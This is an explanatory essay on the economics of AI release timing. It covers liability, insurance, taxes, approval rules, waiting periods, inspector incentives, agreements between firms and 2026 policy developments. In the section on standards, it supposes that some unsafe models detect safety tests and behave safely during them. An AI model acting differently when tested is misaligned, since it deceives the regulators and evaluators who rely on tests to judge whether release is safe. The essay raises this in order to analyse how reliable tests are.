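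Limited assets matter most when the possible harm is rare and enormous. A firm with assets of 20 can pay the 5 it would owe for a harm of 10 that is sure to happen. If the product instead has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is still 10, but the firm would owe 500 and could pay only 20. Its expected payment falls from 5 to 0.2, so it releases the product at once. The largest AI developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, but much of their wealth is the market value of their shares, which would probably collapse after such a disaster.

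Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when the law holds firms liable only for carelessness (negligence) than when they pay for all the harm they cause (strict liability). Suppose courts treat releasing an untested product as careless. A firm that tests would then owe nothing, even if the test misses a fault, so testing first is worth the full 0.7. The firm now tests if it can pay at least about 2.3, rather than 2.9.

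A firm that owes nothing for harm once it has tested a product has no reason to drop a risky one that passes. At p = 0.6, the firm would release the product after a pass, though society would still reject it. Courts would also have to decide how much testing is enough, which is hard when the developer knows more about its tests than any judge.

### Would insurance help?

If an insurer pays the damages, victims' compensation no longer depends on the firm's assets, and the firm pays for the risk through its premium. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy this insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear. He shows that a risk-neutral firm buys no cover if its assets are smaller than the harm.

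Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

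Whether compulsory insurance also makes people more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the firm with assets of 2 must insure against the full liability of 5. An insurer that can check the firm's tests would charge 1.5 for an immediate release and 0.3 for a release after the product passes. Immediate release is then worth −0.1 to the firm and testing first is worth 0.4, just as if the firm could pay the damages itself.

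If the insurer can't judge the tests, it has to charge the same premium whatever the firm does. The firm then gains nothing from testing and prefers to release at once. An insurer that expects this charges 1.5, and at that price the firm is better off abandoning the product. Society then gets nothing from a product that would have been worth 0.8 if tested. Insurers of AI developers would therefore need access to unreleased models and people who know how to test them.

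Shavell also studies a simpler rule that bars anyone with too few assets from the activity. This keeps out the people with the weakest reasons to be careful, but also some whose activity would be worth the risk. He therefore finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. For AI, such a rule would favour the richest developers, whether or not their products were the safest. It also would not make developers who meet the minimum more careful.

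Insurers may not want to cover AI liability. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies, and link this to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

### What if nobody can prove who caused the harm?

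Liability gives even a firm that can pay little reason to wait if its victims don't sue or can't win. If a chatbot's errors cost a million people $10 each, none of them has much reason to sue alone. Fraud victims may not know that a model was involved. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, and courts often accept this unless the developer should have foreseen the crime. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have used another model.

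Slow courts weaken liability too. If an award of 5 comes ten years after the harm and carries no interest, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year treats it as about 1.9 and releases the product immediately.

The timing of release can improve when victims have some difficulty proving their case. Courts normally try to compensate victims in full, so the award in the example would be 10, which would make the firm too cautious if victims always won. If they win only half the time, the firm expects to pay 5, which is the right amount. If users keep much more of the benefit, so that C is 12, the right amount falls to about 0.77, and victims would need to win only about 8% of the time.

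Relying on this would be unwise because a victim's chance of winning in court depends on the kind of harm. A patient can show a court the bad medical advice that a chatbot gave, but the owner of a hacked computer may have no evidence. A developer could therefore be too cautious about medical advice and not cautious enough about cyberattacks. Victims who lose in court also get nothing, even if payments match the harm on average.

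Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, can make up for harm that victims fail to prove. If the harm is 5 and victims win one case in five, a total award of 25 makes the firm's expected payment equal to the harm. The court has to know the chance of winning to set this figure. If it assumes one in five but victims win two in five, the firm expects to pay 10 and becomes too cautious.

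Punitive damages also do nothing if the firm can't pay them. A firm with assets of 10 that loses one case in five expects to pay 2, whether the award is 10 or 25, so it still releases early. The US Supreme Court also limited punitive damages in 2003, saying they should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages for disasters that no developer could pay for. Courts would award them after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, while the developer still had money. Take again the 1% chance of a harm of 1,000, where the firm has assets of 20 and needs to face an expected payment of 5. If a quarter of unsafe products caused a provable near miss first, taking all the firm's assets each time would be just enough. If near misses were rarer, no award could be large enough.

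### How far has the law got?

The United States relies mainly on existing law. As of May 2026, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, it applies ordinary accident law, consumer protection law and industry-specific rules after harm has occurred. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decisions, so the total is a poor guide to who pays when a model causes harm.

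A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops companies from defending themselves in court by claiming that their AI acted autonomously, but victims still have to prove their case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

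The European Union has done more to help victims prove their claims. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to show that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove.

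The directive still leaves gaps. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as money lost to AI-assisted fraud. In most cases, the company also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the fault. This defence gives an AI developer less reason to wait when no good test exists yet, and less reason to invent one. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness, but dropped it in 2025.

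### What if the developer expects less harm than society does?

Even if the courts worked perfectly and every developer could pay damages, a developer that sincerely thought its product was safe would expect to pay very little. Guerreiro and colleagues built their model (latest version May 2026) around disagreement about whether a product is safe.

In the model, the developer can begin with a limited release in the first period to learn about the harm. That harm falls on everyone, including people who don't use the product, as when a social media algorithm distorts an election. In the second period, everyone sees any results from the limited release, and the developer either sells to all households or withdraws the product.

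The chance that a first-period trial produces information is

(number of users / κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result, and α, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much a small trial reveals. If κ is the whole population and α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of the population has an even chance of producing information. With a lower α, a smaller trial would do as well.

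In an example with ten people, one of whom is the developer, the product is worth 1 to each user, and the developer charges exactly that. Each user also does some harm to each of the ten people. Based only on the first period's gains and losses, the developer releases to everyone if each user's expected harm to each person is below 1, because it earns 1 from each user and suffers only its own share of the harm. Society counts the harm to all ten people, so it prefers a release to everyone only if each user's expected harm to each person is below 0.1. Above that level, society prefers to start with a trial.

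Suppose the government taxes the developer for the harm its product actually does to the other nine people. If the developer and society expect the same harm, the developer's limit falls to 0.1, the same as society's. But if the developer expects half as much harm as society does, it will release to everyone until society's estimate reaches 0.2. At 0.15, for example, society expects to lose 0.5 per user, while the developer expects to gain 0.25 after tax. A developer that expects no harm also expects to pay no tax, so the tax doesn't affect its decision.

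The gap widens further if users misjudge what the product does to them. Suppose each user thinks the product is worth 1.5 but loses 0.5 from a harm they don't notice, such as a weaker memory or a habit they can't break. The developer can then charge 1.5. Even if it agrees with society about the harm to others and pays tax on all of it, it releases to everyone up to 0.15 instead of 0.1.

### Could the government tax the expected harm instead?

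A government could tax the developer at release, based on the government's own estimate of the harm. Nobody would have to prove anything afterwards, and the developer's optimism would matter much less. The table shows how far each tax closes the gap in the ten-person example.

| | Releases to everyone if society's estimate of the harm per person is below |
|---|---|
| Society | 0.1 |
| Developer, no tax | 1 or more |
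| Tax on actual harm, developer agrees with society | 0.1 |
| Tax on actual harm, developer expects half the harm | 0.2 |
| Tax on expected harm, developer expects half the harm | 0.105 |
| Tax on expected harm, developer expects no harm | 0.111 |

The small gap that remains comes from the harm the developer expects to suffer itself. To close the gap, the government has to charge optimistic developers slightly more. If society expects a harm of 0.15 per person, the basic tax is 1.35 per user, which is the harm to the other nine people. A developer that expects half that harm should pay 1.425. If the government asked developers what they expected and taxed them accordingly, this developer could save 0.075 per user by claiming to expect the same harm as society.

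In a country of millions, this correction would be negligible, because the developer is only one of the people harmed. The correction for the trial matters more. An optimistic developer expects a trial to bring good news and lead to years of sales, so it values the trial more than society does and wants to include more people. If α is 0.5, κ equals the whole population, and the ideal trial covers a quarter of the population, a developer that values the results 50% more than society does would include about 56%.

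The first-period tax would therefore have to charge the developer for the extra value it puts on the trial's results. That value depends on every future sale, so it doesn't become negligible in a large population. The government can't observe this value, and the developer again pays less tax if it pretends to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that no simple tax per user reaches the best outcome when developers' beliefs are private. The government can still set one rate for all developers, but a rate that suits the average developer makes some trials too large and others too small.

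Limited assets weaken a tax on expected harm less than a tax on actual harm. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer's tax can never exceed its sales revenue in the same period. Suppose that in the ten-person example there is a 10% chance that every user does a harm of 2 to each person, and otherwise no harm. Society's expected net loss is then 1 per user. A tax on actual harm would be 18 per user if the harm occurs, but the developer can pay only 1, so it expects to gain 0.7 per user and releases. A tax on expected harm would be 1.8 per user, so it takes the whole price of 1 in advance. The developer then expects to lose 0.2 per user from its own share of the harm, so it does not release.

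The developer still includes too many people in the trial, because each one costs society 1 on average but costs the developer only 0.2.

### A rule in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by deciding directly how many people get the product. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the developer to a trial of a certain size. After seeing the results, it either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

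In the ten-person example, the regulator requires a trial if it expects a harm of more than 0.1 per person. It approves the product afterwards if the results bring its estimate down to 0.1 or less. If a release were irreversible, a trial would be useless in this model, and the regulator would allow products below 0.1 and forbid the rest.

The regulator can set the limit without knowing what the developer believes. Without a limit, every developer in the model would run a trial at least as large as society wants, so a limit at society's preferred size leads each to choose exactly that size. The rule also works when developers have limited assets, because it doesn't rely on making them pay.

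A harsh enough tax could achieve the same result as the two-stage rule. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the government could tax away everything a developer would gain from choosing any number of users other than the right one. The advantage of the two-stage rule thus comes from letting the regulator choose the number, and a fine can enforce that number as well as a ban can.

Guerreiro and colleagues' conclusion has changed with their model. In the December 2023 version, they assumed that a tiny trial reveals everything about the harm. The developer's mistake was to skip the trial at moderate levels of risk and release to everyone, when society would have tested first. In the March 2025 version, they assumed that larger trials are more likely to produce information, so the developer could also go wrong by including too many people. The newest version keeps that assumption. A regulator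 who had read only the first version might order more trials without limiting their size.

The early version also let the developer choose how novel its product would be, and greater novelty made the harm more uncertain. In that setting, approval alone failed because the developer still built products that were too risky. Combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even when the developer could pay no more than its revenue. In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues still warned that testing and approval would not guarantee an efficient result, because developers might build products that were too risky.

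The two-stage rule reaches the best outcome only in the later versions, where the developer starts with a finished product. It therefore works well for deciding when to release a given model, but a regulator that cares about which models developers build may still need liability as well. A regulator may also struggle to enforce the rule, and approval systems in other industries have a mixed record.

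### What if the regulator is the one who is wrong?

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. The rule is therefore the best one given the regulator's estimate of the harm, but the model can't be used to check whether that estimate is accurate.

Suppose the regulator expects a harm of 0.15 per person and the developer expects half that. If the regulator is right, society loses 0.5 per user from a full release. If the developer is right, society loses 0.25 per user from keeping the product off the market. Leaving aside what a trial could reveal, someone unsure which to believe should want a full release only if the chance that the developer is right exceeds two-thirds. It would not be absurd to trust the people who built the product that much, but they also profit from the release.

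In the model, the developer and the regulator honestly disagree, and neither has better information. Real developers have run their models for months before a regulator sees them, so their confidence may reflect evidence that the regulator lacks. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for actual harm works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. A developer then uses its knowledge to avoid harm it would have to pay for, whereas a regulator that sets the trial size from its own estimate ignores that knowledge.

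The regulator can also be too relaxed. The model assumes that developers are never more worried than society, but a government that wants rapid growth might expect less harm than some developers do. It would then set a limit looser than these developers would choose for themselves, and the release date would again depend on what each developer stood to gain or lose.

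## Would required tests, waiting periods or agreements between firms do better?

Required tests, waiting periods and agreements between firms can all keep a product off the market for longer. The extra time is worthwhile if it produces safety information or lets the developer fix something. Otherwise, these measures postpone the benefits along with the harm.

In the two-firm race described earlier (with p = 0.3, L = 3, C = 1 and D = 6), each firm could run a perfect test, but both released immediately, which was worth 1.0 to society. Suppose a regulator forbids any release in the first period. If the firms test in the meantime, society gets 1.4. If nobody tests, the firms still expect to lose money on the product when the ban ends, so they drop it and society gets nothing.

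### Can a waiting period make products worse?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, claims that a fixed waiting period causes harm beyond the lost time. The paper is a March 2026 preprint, marked as not peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete.

In Qi's model, two firms improve their AI products over time. A better product is worth more to customers and does less harm, but each month of work improves it less than the month before. The first firm to release gets a share k of the customers. Everyone knows in advance how good and how harmful a product will be at any date, so extra time brings better products but no new information.

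Qi's numerical example sets k at 0.7 and discounts profits by about 10% a period. If a period is read as a year, a firm without rivals would release its model after 2.40 years, at 91% of the highest possible quality. With a rival, the first release would come after 0.38 years, at 32% of that quality. Releasing after 2.64 years would be best for society.

A minimum standard solves the problem in this model. If the regulator forbids release below 93% quality, neither firm can get ahead by releasing a worse product. Neither firm wants to wait beyond the standard, because after 2.40 years a further improvement is worth less to a firm than the time it takes. Both therefore release as soon as they meet the standard, at 2.64 years. A tax equal to the harm delays the first release only to 0.78 years, because the firms are still racing.

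Qi's waiting period begins when a firm announces that its model is finished, and the firm can't change the model after that. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the full length of the wait. With a wait of 0.19 years, they would stop changing their models at 0.19 years and still release them at 0.38 years, but at 17% quality.

The preprint's own formulas do not support this. The wait delays the first and second firms' profits equally, so it doesn't change the date at which going first becomes worthwhile. The appendix derives this condition but then subtracts the wait anyway. Under the formulas, firms would still freeze their models at 0.38 years and release them at 0.57, with the same quality as before.

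Qi accepts that the result depends on freezing the model, but says that if work continued, the release would move back by the full wait and quality would rise. That doesn't follow either, because firms that can keep working care only about the release date. They would announce at 0.19 years and release at 0.38, as they would without the rule.

| Rule | First release, in years | Quality at release |
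|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 32% |
| Wait of 0.19 years, model frozen, according to Qi | 0.38 | 17% |
| The same rule, solved from Qi's formulas | 0.57 | 32% |
| Wait of 0.19 years, work continues | 0.38 | 32% |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 93% |

A short waiting period thus neither helps nor does harm in this model. If firms keep working during the wait, one longer than 0.38 years helps, because no firm can announce before it has started. A wait of 2.64 years would match the best standard, but only because Qi assumes that quality depends on time alone.

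Freezing a model can still lower its quality when something outside the rule fixes the release date. If a foreign competitor is about to release and doesn't have to wait, a firm that wants to release on the same date must stop improving its own model earlier.

### What a standard needs

Qi's regulator can measure quality exactly. A real regulator has to infer safety from tests, and may misjudge how accurate those tests are. Suppose it approves any product whose chance of being unsafe is below 10%. With p = 0.3, passing a test that catches 80% of unsafe products lowers that chance to about 8%, so the regulator approves the product. But if some unsafe models detect the test and behave safely during it, the test might catch only 60%. The chance is then about 15%, and a regulator that still assumes 80% approves a product that fails its own standard.

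Developers also have to wait if the standard they must meet hasn't been written, because they don't know what they must prove. Qi points out that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly run late in writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

Someone also has to check the tests, and how governments pay for the checking affects its quality. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a system in which AI companies must hire a licensed private inspector. Good inspectors need expensive tools and staff. Bova and colleagues find that the obvious scheme, paying inspectors a bounty for each careless company they catch, undermines itself.

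Suppose that good tools cost an inspector 1 per company and catch a careless company 80% of the time, and that the bounty is 2. If the company were careless, an inspector with good tools would make 0.6 on average after paying for them. But companies can see how well equipped the inspector is, and they are careful if the tools are good enough. The inspector then catches nobody and loses 1, so inspectors stop buying the tools and companies become careless again.

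Bova and colleagues recommend paying every inspector except those who miss something they should have found. An inspector with good tools then keeps its payment of 1 even when the company has behaved well. But the government has to discover the missed faults itself, so it can't hand the whole job to private inspectors.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can combine approval before release, the power to order a withdrawal, and liability for harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how to combine them when a firm pays for tests before release and then learns more while the product is on sale.

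In the model by Choi and colleagues, the liability they recommend, D/(1 + C), can lead a firm to skip a test that is worth running for society. The firm gets the same share of society's gains as of its losses, but it pays the whole cost of testing. In the basic example, with L = 5, testing first is worth 0.8 to society and 0.4 to the firm, before the cost of the test. If the test costs 0.5, it is still worth running for society, but the firm would lose 0.1 by testing, so it drops the product. At p = 0.22, a test cost of 0.15 would lead the firm to release the product untested, although the test would still be worth running for society.

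Approval rules also affect how much a firm tests. Suppose the regulator decides when a product may go on sale and when it must be withdrawn, and the firm isn't liable for harm. If the product brings no external benefit, the firm keeps testing a doubtful product for too long, because it would bear none of the harm if the product wrongly passed. If the external benefit is large, the firm gives up too soon, because most of the benefit of success would go to other people.

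Henry and colleagues therefore recommend strict standards for approval and withdrawal when C is small, with some liability to discourage firms from persisting with poor products. When C is large, they recommend no liability and more lenient standards, so that firms keep testing.

The external benefit of AI seems to be large, which looks like a reason to protect approved AI products from lawsuits, though a weak one for the most dangerous models. Henry and colleagues model harm that builds up while a product is on sale and that the regulator can stop by ordering a withdrawal. That fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

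The power to withdraw a product also has drawbacks. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) consider activities that are expensive to undo and whose harm becomes clear only after they begin. They find that a regulator should sometimes promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

### Will firms tell the regulator what they know?

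Developers usually know more about their products than any regulator. Callander and Li (2024) show in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that competition can make developers less willing to share what they know.

In one model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology, and firms that know how good their products would be can advise the regulator. One firm, the incumbent, sells the leading product under the old technology. If the incumbent has no rivals, its advice is reliable, because it recommends the new technology only when its new product would be better than the old one.

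When the incumbent has rivals, it recommends the new technology only if its own new product would also beat theirs. The rivals have nothing to lose, so each recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if its product is harmful. A cautious regulator ignores the rivals' recommendations. The table applies the model to firms whose new products each have an even chance of being better than the old one.

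| Number of firms | Chance that at least one new product is better | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition makes a good product more likely and approval less likely. With enough firms, a regulator that isn't too afraid of harm would start approving by default, but would then let through some harmful products that the incumbent could have warned it about.

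Callander and Li use FM radio as an example. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster RCA told the American regulator that FM would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator restricted FM, and listeners went without the better technology for more than a decade.

One remedy is to promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology, so that it has less reason to hide good news. But the monopoly may have to be long. If the incumbent discounts profits by 10% a year and would double its profit until rivals displaced it, it will recommend approval only if it is promised about seven years of protection, which few people would accept in AI.

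These results depend on firms offering advice that the regulator can't check. Callander and Li exclude technologies for which firms can supply hard evidence or run small trials. A required test with results that outsiders can verify therefore solves much of the problem, because the regulator no longer has to work out whose advice to trust. The problem remains for harms that no test reveals.

### Making the race less tempting

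Instead of controlling release dates, a government could reduce what a firm gains by going first. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leading product. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike.

Lower switching costs would work in a similar way. A government could, for example, require AI assistants to let users take their history and settings to a competitor. In the race example, cutting k from 0.9 to 0.6 was enough to make both firms wait. But a smaller first-mover advantage also gives each firm more reason to wait for a rival to take the risk, which was the problem when p was 0.6, and it reduces the reward for developing a product at all.

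Open-weight models have a more serious drawback, because nobody can withdraw them. In one of Qi's extensions, a slower firm that plans to publish its weights can also make the leader release sooner, to earn what it can before a free alternative arrives.

More varied technology weakens the race because a firm gains less from a head start when its rival's product may well fail. But if two products each have a 30% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe rises from 30% when they share the same faults to 51% when their faults are unrelated. Variety leaves average harm the same if each product harms only its own customers, but raises it if one unsafe product is enough to help somebody build a weapon.

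Sharing safety findings adds directly to what each firm knows. In the earlier example with identical products, sharing test results cut the chance of releasing an unsafe one from 44% to 6%. The benefit shrinks if firms respond by all adopting the same test, because they then miss the same problems. Details of how a model fails can also help attackers, so firms may have to share them with a few trusted testers instead of publishing them.

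Choi and colleagues doubt that these measures would be enough, because a firm may still release early just because it fears its rival will. They conclude that direct rules on risky products may be justified.

### When would an agreement hold?

If two firms would both earn more by waiting, they could agree to wait. In the race example, an agreement would raise each firm's profit from 0.25 to 0.35. A firm that broke it would earn 0.43 once, a gain of 0.08, but could then expect its rival to race in every later round, which would lower its own profit by 0.10 a round.

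That threat is enough only if the firms care enough about later rounds. If cheating is discovered at once, the agreement holds as long as the firms value each round at least 44% as much as the one before. If discovery takes an extra round, the figure rises to 67%. An agreement would break down if the firms thought the next model would decide the whole contest.

Even a stable agreement mainly serves the firms' own interests. If they were liable for 1 instead of 3, both would prefer to release immediately and would have no reason to agree to wait, however much harm their products did to others.

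In 2026 the largest developers moved publicly towards an agreement. A letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

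The pledge on evaluators was more specific than the general endorsement. It also addresses the problem of detecting broken promises, because outsiders can easily see a release but not a training run or a model's internal use. An evaluator inside the company, with an employee's access, could notice a broken promise months before the product appeared, but would also need permission to tell somebody.

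Firms would have to agree on what to measure as well. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level before moving to the next. This is closer to a minimum standard than a waiting period, because the delay would end when the evidence was good enough.

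OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Are such agreements legal?

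Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. A week after Amodei's essay, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that American specialists feared a collective slowdown could count as an illegal agreement. Two days later, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) described a lawsuit accusing the four companies of harming their paying subscribers by coordinating to slow development.

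US antitrust law allows a company to decide by itself to slow down, even if it expects others to do the same, so plaintiffs would have to prove that companies agreed to slow down. If they did, the companies would find it difficult to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and held that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

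It is reasonable to treat these agreements with suspicion, as the law does, because they can raise the firms' profits whether or not the public benefits. In the race example, with harm D = 6, an agreement to wait raises the firms' combined profit from 0.5 to 0.7 and everyone else's gain from 0.5 to 0.7. If the harm were only 3 and the firms paid for all of it, the agreement would be just as profitable for them. But everyone else's gain would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, because users would go without the product and the firms would have paid for any harm anyway.

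OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News reports. A law requiring firms to delay would avoid that question, because they would not need to agree among themselves.

### Who would write the rules?

Established developers could use safety rules to keep out competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it. A draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and one of its main lobbyists promised changes, including to how the bill dealt with state laws.

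The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and mostly distrust the industry. Business has less power over an issue once voters care about it. This may be truer of a law's main terms than of its technical details, which get less attention.

Developers may also want a slowdown for financial reasons. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would help developers become profitable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, and his company sells the chips that a faster race requires. Having a financial interest doesn't make either side wrong.

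Much depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei says they should apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but leaves the regulator to define the boundary. A low threshold would impose costly tests on start-ups, while a high one would exempt models almost as capable as the best.

### Which rules can actually stop a release?

Most of the rules in force or agreed by December 2026 require developers to report something or let somebody check it. Few let a government stop a release.

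| Rule | What developers must do | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | No approval needed, but the European Commission can demand restrictions or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and information about new models | None before release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents quickly | None before release |
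| White House accord | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | Left to the company |
| China's rules for public AI services | Register and pass a security assessment | The regulator can refuse |

Qi treats the EU's AI Act as a minimum standard that prevents release until a developer meets it. The Act works this way for some specialised high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed those requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must run tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but decides for itself when to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaching these duties. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

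A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents.

Reporting requirements can still affect timing indirectly. If a developer publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, victims can quote the plan in court, which raises the developer's expected liability. Audits, the subject of further Californian laws in 2026, can reveal that a test was unfinished. But an audit delays a release only if the developer has to wait for the result or fears what the auditor will report.

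The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These steps could produce useful information, but each company still chooses its own auditor and release dates.

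Amodei wants Congress to go further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that his November essay proposes compulsory testing by the government or licensed independent organisations, and a regulator that could block a dangerous model. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. He would also keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, whereas Henry and colleagues recommend the opposite for products with a large external benefit.

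His proposal includes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Safety work would be partly exempt, so developers could study and repair the model. Unlike a simple ban on release, this limits the risk that a company will get further ahead by privately using a finished model to develop better ones. The wait produces information only if the developer does that safety work, so it would be better to end it when specified tests are complete than on a fixed day.

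### What about developers abroad?

The usual objection to all these rules is that foreign developers will not follow them. Choi and colleagues accept that international competition makes regulation difficult, and note that the American government has made removing "red tape" a priority. In the race example, a firm that has to wait while its rival releases earns 0.07 instead of 0.25, and its delay may not protect anyone.

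A country can avoid part of this problem by applying its rules to every product sold there, wherever the developer is based. Foreign firms then gain no head start in that market by skipping the tests. They can still get ahead elsewhere, and sales rules are hard to enforce against a model that people can download.

How much required testing shrinks a country's technological lead also depends on whether a developer can train its next model during the tests. Suppose that testing adds six weeks to every release. If training can continue, each model arrives six weeks late, and the lead shrinks by six weeks once. If the developer has to finish testing each model before it starts on the next, the delays add up to 24 weeks over four models, which would eliminate a three-month lead that would have survived a single six-week delay.

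Some required checks also protect the lead. A developer that has to secure its model weights before release is less likely to have them stolen by a foreign government, which could use them to catch up almost immediately.

These replies don't help much if the harm crosses borders, as it would if a foreign model helped someone attack computers everywhere. Choi and colleagues suggest that the United States and China may have to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet governments could count each other's missiles from satellites, but nobody can count copies of a model that way. An agreement on AI would therefore probably have to cover things that inspectors can see, such as large data centres, or give inspectors access to the laboratories.
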